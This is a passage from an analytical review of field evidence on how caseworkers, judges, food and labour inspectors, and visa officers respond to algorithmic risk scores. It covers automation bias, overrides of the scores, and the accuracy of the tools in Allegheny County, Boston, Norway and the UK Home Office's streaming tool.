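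The researchers say the effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, although teams consulted the score more often over time. They give no estimates for separate periods, so the size of the decline is unclear. Staff may have learned from the score and applied those lessons without it, or started to disregard it after looking at it. The predictions may also have become less accurate as life changed after the pandemic. An agency would need to know which had happened, because retraining the model wouldn't help if staff were disregarding the score. In the Colorado trial, the benefit was similar across the first three quarters of children to enter the sample and absent in the last quarter, but children in the last quarter also had the least time to appear in hospital records.

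This county also provides a rare field test of colour bands. Haim and Vaithianathan compared families whose predicted probabilities fell just above and just below each cut-off. Their real risks were almost the same, so a jump in investigations at the cut-off would suggest that staff were responding to the display. At most cut-offs there was no jump. Moving from orange to red led to more investigations, including formal ones, but moving from "very low" to "low" led to fewer, the opposite of the expected response to a higher warning. With four cut-offs and two outcomes to test, either change could be due to chance. The colour and the label also changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

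Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies might investigate every high-risk family by default unless the team gives reasons not to. They point out that the score predicts removals from home better than staff decisions do. That comparison favors the score, because its designers built it to predict removals, while staff weren't trying to predict them when they decided whom to visit. Grimon and Mills, who judged decisions by children's later hospital visits, saw little to gain from making staff follow the score more closely.

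### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced a score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. Call workers used the score individually rather than in teams. A software fault wrongly set some inputs to zero, so the displayed score was sometimes too low or, less often, too high. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with what the workers had seen.

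Workers investigated families with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was right, so they were not simply following the screen. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported their concern. The agency offered services to more than half of the families with understated scores that it investigated, but to only 15% of the other families it investigated.

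Workers also took the tool into account. The county still investigated about 45% of calls after the launch, but it chose more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. The share of investigations that led to services or connected the family to an existing case rose from 37% to 44%. This share is a kind of hit rate, and its rise is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

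Allegheny also used the score for blocking, described in an earlier section. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal reached 18, a worker could not close the case without a supervisor's approval. Before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the families whose correct score would have triggered this rule, compared with 71% afterwards. Staff still did not investigate 34% of the families that the screen flagged, or 43% of those it flagged by mistake.

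Workers and supervisors recognised many of the wrong flags and closed 43% of those cases without investigating. But they still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged families, which is more than the county's average for all calls. Nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the flag, so the researchers can't say how many needless visits it caused. There was little sign of strong automation bias, since staff who deferred to the flag would have closed far fewer flagged cases.

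Among families whose correct score should have triggered the rule, staff investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even a much lower one. That suggests that a falsely low score did no harm. But if the displayed score made no difference to these families, it is hard to see why the rate rose by 13 points when the county introduced the score. Perhaps the fault happened to affect families whose calls were more alarming in other ways. In that case, staff were responding to the calls, and the study overstates how well they spotted wrong scores.

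The researchers think it helped that workers could open the original records, which still had the correct information. The workers had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, so it was unclear whether new recruits would manage as well.

### Senior, junior and temporary staff

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied that question in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 28,736 calls to the same hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. They compared 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the launch, with 16 junior workers, who had started after it, and 49 temporary staff.

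Junior workers' decisions tracked the score more closely than senior workers' did. Among otherwise similar calls, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher chance of investigation when a junior worker handled the call, and a 0.8 point higher chance when a senior worker did. Across the whole scale, the difference was about 21 percentage points for junior workers and 15 for senior workers. Temporary staff resembled senior workers, perhaps because they used the tool too seldom to rely on it.

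Senior workers also investigated more families at every score. After adjusting for the details of the call, the gap between senior and junior staff was nearly ten percentage points at the lowest score and about four at the highest. A family with a low score was therefore much more likely to get a visit if a senior worker took the call. Senior workers may have had better judgement or been too cautious, but Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of maltreatment to tell which. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave experienced staff the more complex cases, which could explain part of the gap.

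Junior workers followed the score more closely, but they were not noticeably worse at handling its mistakes. When the displayed score was too low, junior, senior and temporary staff were all about 14 or 15 points more likely to investigate than would be expected from that score alone. (These figures exclude the highest scores, where the supervisor rule applied.) Recruits who had never worked without the tool therefore coped as well as the veterans, at least while they could check the original records and work beside colleagues who had learned the job without it. It is unknown whether this would last after the veterans left, and Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies to preserve those workers' knowledge.

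Staff of all kinds were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Across all calls, an understated score raised the chance of investigation by about 12 percentage points compared with a correct score of the same value, while an overstated one lowered it by less than 4. Staff may have cared more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a safe family. The overstatements may also have been smaller and harder to notice, since the fault mostly deleted information that would have raised the score. A food inspector with too many visits to make might show the opposite pattern, accepting a falsely low risk rating because it meant fewer visits.

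### Judges shown pretrial scores

Judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial are a useful comparison, since they usually decide alone and can do serious harm by being too strict. Reformers hoped that risk scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises one study that found no effect and another that found a much smaller fall than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how far they followed the recommendations. That agrees with the modest effects reported in *Man and machine*. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges in whiter counties were more willing to accept a recommendation to release low-risk defendants. For moderate-risk defendants, judges overrode the recommended lenient terms more often when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. Another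 study found that judges in Maryland, where human errors had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations, tended to accept mistakes that were too lenient towards violent offenders and to discount those that were too harsh. By contrast, Allegheny's call workers mostly corrected scores that were too low and let those that were too high stand.

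## Field studies of inspectors given predictions

In the Colorado trial, the investigators who visited families did not see the score, so it could not influence what they noticed in the home. Food inspectors usually read the predictions themselves, then inspect the kitchens and write the reports, so a prediction can change both where they go and what they find there.

Predictions can raise the hit rate by sending inspectors to worse premises or by making them search harder, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose an inspector finds serious breaches at 12 of 100 kitchens she chose herself and at 20 of 100 that software chose. The software may have picked dirtier kitchens. Or she may have searched harder because she knew the software had flagged them, in which case she would have found breaches at more than 12 of her own kitchens if she had searched as hard there. The software is worth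 buying if it picks dirtier kitchens, but if it only makes her search harder, her manager could get the same benefit by asking her to search that hard everywhere.

### Boston's mixed lists

Boston's restaurant inspectors are supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reach only about 40% of them. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, studied a pilot in which the city gave inspectors predictions from two algorithms. Most of the figures below come from a 2022 draft of the paper (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues).

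The simple algorithm ranked the restaurants in each district by their average number of violations at past inspections. The sophisticated one, a random forest, averaged the predictions of 1,001 decision trees. It used past inspections along with reviews, star ratings, prices and opening hours from the review website Yelp. It came from a public contest that more than 700 people signed up for, the subject of Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues' *Crowdsourcing City Government* (2016). According to an earlier draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues' *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), the city chose the runner-up over the winner because its own staff could run it much more easily.

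The pilot ran for four two-week periods in February and March 2016. Before each period, inspectors listed the restaurants they intended to visit, in order. The city's data staff then added an equal number of restaurants from the top of each algorithm's ranking, removed duplicates and shuffled the names. The department asked inspectors to work down the shuffled list and told them that data staff had added restaurants more likely to have violations, but it didn't mention an algorithm. Inspectors could still recognise the additions because they had chosen the other names themselves.

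The lists held 1,042 restaurants, far more than the inspectors could manage, and they visited 361 of them. The main analysis covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. Inspectors visited 280 of these. If they had worked down the shuffled lists, they would have visited about 42% of each kind. In the table, a minor fault such as a building defect counts for 1 point, a critical violation for 2, and a violation that creates a risk of food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration, for 5.

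| Who ranked it in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Sophisticated algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were twice as likely to visit a restaurant that only they had picked as one that only an algorithm had picked, and nearly all of them favoured their own choices. Yet the algorithms' picks averaged about five more violation points, equivalent to one extra violation of the most serious kind.

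When they overrode the rankings, inspectors skipped 148 restaurants that only one of the algorithms had ranked. If these were as dirty as the ones they did visit, inspecting them instead of 148 of the inspectors' own picks would have uncovered about 730 points more than the roughly 2,600 they found, a gain of 28%.

That estimate may be too high, because inspectors may have used local knowledge to visit the dirtiest of the restaurants the algorithms suggested, and nobody knows how dirty the unvisited ones were. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors hadn't favoured the restaurants the algorithms ranked higher, but inspectors could still have chosen using facts the algorithms lacked. Even so, the algorithms' picks would be no dirtier overall than the inspectors' own only if the unvisited ones averaged about five points, less than half the average for the visited ones. Inspectors are unlikely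 to have chosen that well, so the algorithms probably did identify dirtier restaurants, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the table shows.

The comparison between the algorithms is much less certain. They differed by only 0.15 points, but inspectors visited fewer than 30 of the restaurants each algorithm picked separately, so either could be about four points better. The pilot shows that a simple average of past violations can be useful, but leaves open whether Yelp data add anything.

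### Whether inspectors were pursuing other aims

Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors' overrides did not improve outcomes. One reply is that an inspector's job involves more than finding as many violations as possible, so a list can predict violations better and still be a worse plan for the inspector's week.

This reply has some force because the department asked inspectors for the order in which they intended to visit restaurants, not for the order of risk. An inspector who planned a convenient route would therefore look like a poor judge of hygiene. The researchers treat the rankings as predictions because the department had told inspectors to put likely violators first. That is reasonable, but the five-point gap may partly reflect inspectors' aims other than finding violations.

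The researchers tested four other aims, including saving travel. Inspectors most often cited distance as their reason for departing from the list. But on many trips, an unvisited restaurant from an algorithm's ranking was closer than the one the inspector drove to next, so distance didn't force inspectors to reject the algorithms' suggestions. This comparison is a poor test of whether inspectors saved travel, because with a dozen or more unvisited restaurants in a district, one will often be closer than the next stop on even a well-planned route. A fairer test would compare the total mileage of an inspector's actual day with that of a day planned around the algorithms' picks.

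Some inspectors may have wanted to catch up on overdue visits. The restaurants ranked only by inspectors had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's picks and 153 for the sophisticated one's. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the reported *p*-value of 0.23 for the 28-day gap implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 18 days less to 73 days more, so inspectors may well have given overdue restaurants some priority. The department has to decide whether reaching a restaurant that has waited four weeks longer justifies missing a serious violation elsewhere.

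The evidence on serious violations counts more against the inspectors. The restaurants they picked averaged 1.1 violations of the most serious kind, compared with about 1.5 for the algorithms' picks. Their average should have been the higher one if they were passing over many trivial faults to catch a few grave ones. Inspectors also did not clearly favour popular restaurants, where a lapse would endanger more people.

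Fairness was not among the four aims, but Glaeser and colleagues accept in their 2019 draft that it might have motivated some overrides, and they say their results don't prove that inspectors made poor decisions. They also found that the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to prioritise restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and some inspection departments told them that such targeting was a sensitive issue. Ho, in a study of equity in food safety enforcement, warns that proposals to target inspections with big data would have the opposite effect, shifting resources away from minority and immigrant areas. An inspector could object to either pattern, because more inspections burden owners and fewer leave their customers less protected. There is no sign that Boston's inspectors had such objections in mind, since they explained their choices by distance and their own view of the risk.

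The pilot also couldn't test whether inspections deter violations. If inspectors visit only restaurants with bad records, owners of restaurants with good records may learn that they can relax. Some visits that find nothing may keep other kitchens clean, but a count of violations doesn't measure that benefit.

The most likely explanation for the overrides is that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, cheaper restaurants and older businesses. The restaurants that only inspectors had ranked were on average 7.3 years old, compared with 3.2 for the simple algorithm's picks and 1.7 for the sophisticated algorithm's. About 10% of the inspectors' restaurants were chains, compared with 4% of the simple algorithm's picks and none of the sophisticated algorithm's. Hostility to algorithms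 is a less likely explanation because the department hadn't mentioned an algorithm, and inspectors had reportedly welcomed the idea of using data. Friendship with owners is also unlikely to explain much, since inspectors changed districts every two years.

The researchers changed their account of inspectors' motives between versions. In the 2022 draft, they found little evidence that inspectors had served the department's other objectives. In the published abstract, they accept that inspectors had such objectives in mind, writing that they overrode the recommendations "partly to consider other organizational objectives", but without improving outcomes. The evidence that the overrides achieved nothing is weaker than the evidence that inspectors missed violations, because it comes from small samples and leaves out fairness and deterrence.

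### Discretion in other cities

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to decide where to go. The 2022 draft gives details for 29 of them, covering 37 American cities. Three quarters were behind on their inspections, but only seven used data-driven algorithms to guide visits. Those that had tried sophisticated versions had all returned to something simpler. Departments that used no algorithm usually said they lacked the data or expertise, although they all had past inspection records, the only data Boston's simple algorithm needed.

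Managers gave practical reasons for leaving the choice to inspectors. One pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier, and more careless, when the season begins, which software might not take into account. Another wanted inspectors to cluster their visits instead of driving across the county. A third compared a fast-food chain, where a hamburger sits out for 20 minutes at most, with a small restaurant, where it might sit out all day. Two departments said that discretion helps prevent burnout, a benefit that counting violations wouldn't measure.

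In one department with algorithmic recommendations, 14 of the 36 inspectors never used them and only four used them every week. Yet nearly half of the inspectors surveyed called the tool useful or extremely useful. The department reported that an earlier version, based on Twitter posts, was 64% more effective than inspectors' own choices. Inspectors with three to nine years' experience were the most likely to use the recommendations (12 out of 15), while about half of the newest and the most senior did. This differs from Allegheny County, where newer staff followed the score more closely than veterans, but the groups here are too small to contradict that finding.

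Boston kept experimenting for a few years after the pilot, then went back to scheduling visits based on the required number of inspections and on complaints.

Chicago's page *Food Inspection Forecasting* says the city's analysts combined about 100,000 inspection results with complaints and business data to predict critical violations. According to Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015), prioritizing the restaurants flagged by the forecast over two months led inspectors to find critical violations an average of 7.5 days sooner. That figure depends on an estimate of when inspectors would otherwise have arrived, and it measures timing, not the number of violations found. If inspectors eventually visit every restaurant, a better order only helps them find violations sooner. The order also determines which violations they miss when they don't visit every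 restaurant, as in Boston, where they reach 40%.

### Impressions carried from one visit to the next

The number of violations an inspector cites depends partly on what has already happened that day, even if she has never seen a risk score. Ibáñez and Toffel studied how inspectors' schedules affect the violations they cite. According to The Counter's article *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, they found that each additional violation at one inspection raised the number cited at the next by 1.5%. An inspector who finds ten more violations than usual at one restaurant would therefore cite about 15% more at the next, even if conditions there are no worse than usual.

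The number of violations cited also fell by 3.2% with each successive inspection in a day. Ibáñez and Toffel attribute this to fatigue, since inspectors have to notice a violation, document it and sometimes defend it to the staff. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018), inspectors also worked faster and cited fewer violations when they were likely to finish later than usual.

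These effects could make a ranked list look more accurate than it is. Suppose an inspector visits five equally dirty kitchens, from the highest risk score to the lowest. At the fifth, she'll cite about 12% fewer violations than if she had gone there first. She'll therefore record more violations at the kitchen with the highest score, only because of the order of her visits. The carry-over effect could offset some of this, because a bad first kitchen would make her stricter at the next. A shuffled list like Boston's avoids the problem only if inspectors follow its order.

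Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than those who had been there before. An earlier version of the paper attributes the gap partly to differences in strictness between inspectors and partly to new inspectors having "fresher eyes". The gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant more often. This complicates the managers' argument that inspectors know their restaurants best, because knowing a restaurant may help an inspector decide whether it needs a visit but also make her less likely to notice problems once she is there.

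Whether an inspector is new to a restaurant also affects any score based on past violations. Suppose two restaurants are equally dirty, and a returning inspector would cite ten violations at either. If one of them gets a new inspector at every visit, its average will be closer to 13, and Boston's simple algorithm would rank it as riskier.

Inspectors in Boston knew that data staff considered the added restaurants more likely to have violations, so they may have searched them more closely. A 27% increase, as large as the effect of a new inspector in Florida, would add less than two points to the 6.8 found at the inspectors' own picks, but the actual gap between the two groups was five points. Most of the gap therefore came from which restaurants they inspected, unless expecting violations has a much stronger effect than a change of inspector.

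A predicted rating might influence an inspector more than the last kitchen she inspected does, because the prediction is about the place she is about to inspect. However, the staged-kitchen experiment in London found no significant effect of an earlier rating.

### Machine-made checklists in Norway

The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority has used predictions both to choose workplaces and to decide what inspectors check when they arrive. It oversees more than 220,000 enterprises, according to *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024) from EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work. Its inspectors combine tip-offs and official reports with their own expertise. In *The future role of big data and machine learning*, EU-OSHA describes a Norwegian tool that appears to pick out high-risk companies with considerable precision, and suggests combining such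 tools with human judgement. As Boston found, precise predictions improve targeting only if inspectors act on them. Nordic Labour Journal's *Risk-based inspections on the wrong track?* reports that the authority has faced criticism for its choice of targets, even though it has made developing risk-based tools a priority.

Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*, tested the use of predictions during inspections. Two of the four researchers worked for the authority. Inspectors chose which businesses to visit, as usual, so the software could change only what they looked for there.

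Labour inspectors work through a checklist of legal requirements, such as written contracts and limits on working hours. The authority has 369 standard checklists, and it can be hard to pick the right one. The new software instead built a checklist for each business from 1,967 possible questions and the records of 59,989 past inspections. It used the answers at similar businesses to estimate the probability that this one would break each rule, then selected the questions for which that probability was high.

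Inspectors used the software on a tablet. They entered the industry and municipality to bring up the checklist, which was grouped by topic. After they had answered every question on a topic, the software could use the answers to suggest another question. It showed which earlier answer had contributed most to the suggestion. Inspectors could decline the extra question, but the researchers encouraged them to accept it. The researchers kept the estimated probabilities off the main screen to avoid clutter, but made them available in a spreadsheet.

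Seven inspectors volunteered. Between March and October 2022, they carried out 69 inspections with the new checklists and 171 with ordinary ones.

| Industry | Violations per inspection, new | Violations per inspection, ordinary | Questions finding a violation, new | Questions finding a violation, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 9.0 | 7.5 | 53% | 42% |
| Construction | 2.9 | 2.9 | 17% | 14% |
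| Other | 3.5 | 2.8 | 22% | 15% |
| All | 6.0 | 3.7 | 35% | 15% |

Inspectors found 63% more violations per inspection with the new checklists (bottom row), mostly because they inspected a different mix of businesses. Almost half of the inspections with new checklists were at hotels and restaurants, where inspectors find the most violations, while most of the ordinary inspections were at construction firms. If the ordinary inspections had covered the same mix of industries, they would have averaged about 5.1 violations, and the increase would have been 19%.

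Flogard and colleagues describe the increases in violations at hotels and restaurants and in the "other" group as significant, but their margins of error, which appear to be standard errors, don't support this. The increase of 1.5 violations at hotels and restaurants is about one and a half times its standard error, and the usual test requires about twice. The 19% increase also falls just short. There is stronger evidence that the share of questions that found a violation rose, except in construction, where the increase could easily be due to chance.

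In construction, the new checklists saved time because they had about 17 questions instead of 22, and inspectors found as many violations with them. But the software is designed to maximise the number of violations found, so a question about a common paperwork fault could displace one about a rare but deadly hazard. The study can't measure how often this happened, because nobody knows which violations inspectors would have found by asking the missing questions.

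The extra violations don't seem to have been trivial. At hotels and restaurants, the authority reacted to about 70% of violations, whichever kind of checklist the inspector had used.

Inspectors may have found more violations because the new checklists had better questions, or because they expected violations where the software predicted them. The design can't fully separate these explanations. Inspectors also decided when to use the tablet, and may have taken it to businesses they already suspected. Some evidence suggests, however, that they didn't simply confirm the predictions. Tests on past data had suggested that between 32% and 50% of the questions on the new checklists would reveal a violation. In the field, after adjustment for the mix of industries, 24% did, compared with 17% for ordinary checklists. If inspectors had recorded a violation wherever the software predicted one, the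 result would have been closer to the forecast. The ordinary checklists performed almost exactly as past data had suggested and only the new ones fell short, which is a reason for agencies to be cautious about relying on a supplier's tests.

The questions that the software added during a visit worked well in some industries and badly in others. Inspectors found a violation with 71% of these questions at hotels and restaurants, but with only 12% in the "other" group. The rate for the new checklists as a whole was 22%.

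Most inspectors said they found more significant violations with the new checklists, including some they wouldn't normally have thought of, and that the probabilities helped them. They also said the lists were harder to memorise and needed more attention during the visit, and that the extra violations meant more work afterwards. Inspectors with fixed hours might therefore complete fewer inspections, which would offset some of the gain. The authority planned to develop the software for use across the country.

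### The UK food-hygiene pilot

The Food Standards Agency's prediction tool was meant to help with a backlog of new food businesses that built up during the pandemic. These businesses had never been inspected, so a method like Boston's simple algorithm, which needs past violations, could not have ranked them. The agency's model instead used about 120 pieces of information, including the type of business, its size and opening hours, and census data on the area around it. *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* describes a list of the variables that the blogger aodhanlutetiae obtained through a freedom-of-information request. They included local residents' country of birth and language, and apparently whether the outlet could be described as Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian. A café's predicted rating of 2 could therefore depend more on its neighbours and menu than on conditions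 in its kitchen.

Fifteen local authorities took part in the six-week pilot in 2022, which aodhanlutetiae describes as a £100,000 trial. Officers could see the predictions as a table, on a map or in a downloadable file. The format could affect which businesses they visited. A map makes it easy to consider risk together with distance, which Boston's inspectors said their lists did not account for. With a file, officers can sort the predictions by probability to get a ranked list.

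Jesse Williams, who ran the rating scheme, repeated the Food Standards Agency's worry about biased inspections to Government Transformation in *How AI can help local authorities prioritise food inspections*. The agency's official record listed impact assessments and regular discussions with experts as precautions, but neither kept the prediction from the officer who would inspect the business. The agency also gave councils a guide warning them not to choose businesses to inspect based on the prediction alone.

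For the pilot, the agency planned to ask councils about the time they saved, the tool's usefulness and design, and whether Welsh councils needed a bilingual version. It did not list any comparison of ratings from officers who had seen a prediction with ratings from officers who hadn't, so the pilot wasn't set up to find out whether the worry was justified.

Without that comparison, inspectors' bias towards the predictions could have been mistaken for accuracy in the model. Suppose the model predicts a 2 for a kitchen that officers would otherwise rate 4, and seeing the prediction pulls their average rating a quarter of the way towards it, to 3.5. The model's error appears to shrink from 2 points to 1.5. If this happened everywhere, every measured error would shrink by a quarter, and the model would look better without having improved. The agency had also provided for users to feed inspection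 results back into the model, which would then have learned from ratings that its earlier predictions had influenced.

In its June 2023 case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, the agency says it decided not to put the tool into live use "owing to multiple reasons and competing priorities". It lists among the limitations of its approach that some of those involved weren't ready for an AI tool and that they judged the accuracy of predictions in different ways.

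The blogger gives two more specific reasons. The agency had "ethical concerns" that data on demographics and types of food could produce biases against certain businesses, and many councils had meanwhile found their own ways to deal with the backlog. Neither account gives bias among inspectors as a reason or reports whether the predictions helped officers find more problems. The government published the tool's record in its register of public-sector algorithms in February 2024, eight months after the case study, but the record still described the tool as entering its testing phase.

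The agency has since begun to pilot AI during inspections. According to a minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament in *Food Standards Agency*, mobile applications help staff collate their notes while they inspect meat businesses, with the aim of making reports more uniform. The applications do not influence which businesses staff visit, but could affect what staff record.

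## Inspection reports and court rulings on licensing and visa decisions

Visa officers usually have to decide from the application alone, without the direct evidence that an inspector finds in a kitchen. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a *streaming tool* that labelled visa applications green, amber or red. This is the best-documented case of a coloured rating shown to officials who grant or refuse permission.

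Most of the public evidence comes from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who examines the Home Office's work and whose reports go to Parliament. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes a tool that rated the risk of visa applications at two of the centres where officers decide them. Staff entered each application, and the tool ran through a series of yes/no questions, using data on known abuses such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. Green meant low risk, and amber meant medium risk, with little evidence or evidence that pointed both ways. Red meant high risk, with "a greater likelihood of refusal".

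Under that definition, a red rating partly predicts the officer's own decision, so an officer who saw a red rating learned what her colleagues would probably do with the case. A food business's score predicts breaches, which an inspector can then check for.

### What the Croydon figures show

Bolt obtained the decisions on visit visas at Croydon, in south London, for January and February 2017. The numbers of refusals in the last column are calculated from his percentages.

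| Rating | Applications | Share granted | Number refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 494 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 693 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 3,301 |

Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. Red applications made up 27% of all applications and 74% of refusals. But a red rating did not mean automatic refusal, since officers granted about 3,120 red applications.

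The gap doesn't prove that the colours changed any decisions. If the tool sorted applications well, red applicants would more often have weak finances or false documents, and officers would refuse more of them even without seeing the colours. The table below gives two invented accounts of what officers would have done without the colours, both consistent with the published figures.

| Rating | Actual refusals | Refusals without colours, if colours had no effect | Refusals without colours, if colours had a strong effect |
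|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.6% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Red | 51.4% | 51.4% | 35% |

If the second account is right, the colours led officers to refuse about 1,050 applicants rated red whom they would otherwise have admitted, and to admit about 590 rated green whom they would otherwise have refused.

Croydon's figures for settlement, which allows people to live in the UK, show the opposite pattern. Officers granted 72.22% of red applications but only 62.5% of amber ones, which would be odd if a red rating made them stricter. But Bolt gives no counts, and the percentages match 13 out of 18 and 5 out of 8, so the difference may come from only a few cases.

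The most reliable way to distinguish between the two accounts would be to withhold the colour from a random share of applications, as the Colorado county did with its child-protection score. The Home Office could also have run some weaker tests. Croydon staff told inspectors that somebody had once temporarily deleted a question from the tool, which turned some green applications amber. Comparing refusals in those cases with refusals in similar cases a week earlier would have shown how an amber rating affected decisions. A comparison of Croydon with Istanbul, which adopted the tool more than a year later, might also have shown this, though the two centres dealt with applicants from different countries.

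Even these tests would have measured the effect of extra checks along with the colour's effect on officers' judgement. Amber and red applications received these checks, which the Home Office calls *enrichment*, such as a telephone call to the applicant's employer. If the call exposes a false payslip, the officer refuses the application partly because of the colour, but has done nothing wrong. To tell this apart from bias, a researcher would need to know which checks officers made and what they found.

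Another approach would be to give old files to new officers with the colours removed and see whether they reached the same decisions. Home Office guidance had made that difficult by telling officers who granted a green application to keep only a note of their reasons and no documents. In all, inspectors sampled 409 decisions at the two centres and couldn't confirm from the surviving papers that 81 of them were reasonable.

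The Home Office also cannot easily check its decisions against what visitors later did. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the Home Office has published no data since 2020 on how many visa holders have no record of leaving, and that its travel records miss some departures. Better records would still cover only the people it admitted, so they could help identify applicants rated green whom officers should have refused, but not applicants rated red whom officers should have let in.

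### Six minutes for a green application

The colour also determined how many decisions an officer had to make in a day. The last column is based on a 7.5-hour working day.

| Rating | Daily target at Croydon | Minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 |
| Amber | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 25 | 18 |

The daily targets gave officers less time for applications rated green, even when the rating was wrong. An officer who noticed something odd in a green application had six minutes to resolve it, and taking longer left less time for the next case. Allowing less time for easier cases is reasonable, and Bolt accepted that the centres needed daily targets to cope with their workload. Istanbul also had a "super green" rating, with a target of 100 decisions a day. In the autumn of 2016, when applications rose, its officers averaged 137 decisions a day across all ratings, or just over three minutes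 each. Managers said that borrowed staff and slightly longer days might explain part of that figure.

Disagreeing with the tool also took more work. An officer who wanted to grant a red application had to get a manager's approval first, though the manager could give it orally. Refusing a green application triggered a review, and the officer had to write a refusal notice and keep copies of the relevant documents. Granting a green application required no approval or copies. An officer under pressure might therefore follow the colour rating even if she disagreed with it.

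Managers didn't have to review decisions that agreed with the rating, except as part of general quality checks. The required reviews were therefore poorly suited to catching over-trust, because an officer who trusts a wrong colour makes a decision that agrees with it. In those two months at Croydon, officers granted about 13,070 green applications and refused about 3,300 red ones. If the colour had misled them in 2% of these cases, they would have made about 330 mistakes that no rule required a manager to review.

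More than 3,600 decisions went against the rating. Croydon had five managers to check them instead of the eight it was supposed to have, which meant about 18 checks per manager every working day. Managers there told inspectors they had been unable to check any random samples.

Inspectors found signs that officers were using the colour rating as part of their reasoning. In 13 of the Croydon files they sampled, officers had justified a grant with almost the same block of text. It included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low" but nothing specific to the applicant. In an amber case, a similar block recorded that the officer had made extra checks, but the Home Office admitted that nobody had made them.

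Inspectors also disputed 11 of the 49 visit refusals they sampled in Croydon. The Home Office reversed three, upheld one and agreed to reconsider the other seven. Managers had said earlier that the colour was only an indicator of risk, but they appeared to use it to defend decisions that inspectors challenged.

An officer at Istanbul refused a visa to a delivery driver in Israel who had applied to visit the UK for five days with his wife and son. His employer, a large soft drinks company, was giving the trip to 700 staff and relatives. The company had confirmed everything the driver said when the Home Office contacted it, but the officer refused him partly for lack of evidence that the company could afford the trip. By the time the Home Office reversed the decision, the group had already travelled. The company then withdrew its offer to pay, and the Home Office refused him a second time.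 Bolt doesn't give the colour of his application, so the case is evidence of poor decisions but doesn't show whether the tool influenced them.

### The warning and the Home Office's replies

Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". He was most concerned about confirmation bias in green cases, where officers had the least time and managers did the fewest checks. He recommended that the Home Office change its review rules to account for this bias.

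The Home Office rejected that recommendation. It replied that officers had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules, whatever its colour, and that a review system introduced in April 2017 included daily random checks, which would cover some green grants. Random checks were the right remedy for the gap that Bolt had found. But in saying that officers had to assess every application, the Home Office did not address Bolt's question of whether they actually did so in six minutes.

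*An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020), a later report by Bolt, describes a more elaborate tool that added up scores for nationality, age, reason for travel, travel history and other factors, including the past year's record of immigration abuse among similar applicants. Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. He watched one officer grant two linked red applications once satisfied about the applicants' work, income and purpose. Among African visitors, Croydon was granting 55% of red applications and 99.5% of green ones. Bolt was less sure that officers judged every green application on its merits, because they refused so few, had demanding targets and had little capacity for checks.

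A 99.5% grant rate could mean that the tool was very good at finding safe applicants or that officers had stopped looking for unsafe ones. The Home Office's guidance gave officers conflicting signals. It told centres not to set expected grant rates for each colour, because this might lead to unconscious bias, but its review rules said that green cases "should normally fall to be issued" and that refusals should be minimal if the tool was working properly.

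An internal review of Indian applications in 2018 found that officers granted 65% of red applications and 88% of amber ones, and concluded that the tool's criteria "could be tighter". This conclusion judges the tool by the officers' decisions. But if officers partly follow the colours, adjusting the tool until they refuse more red applications would increase agreement between the officers and the tool without necessarily improving anyone's judgement.

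The new review system was also short of staff. Managers had authorised exemptions from it, including "light-touch" reviews, and in the summer of 2018 eight managers at Croydon were reviewing the work of 45 officers. At all four centres that inspectors visited, some staff worried that officers relied too much on the tool and were losing the skill to assess risk themselves.

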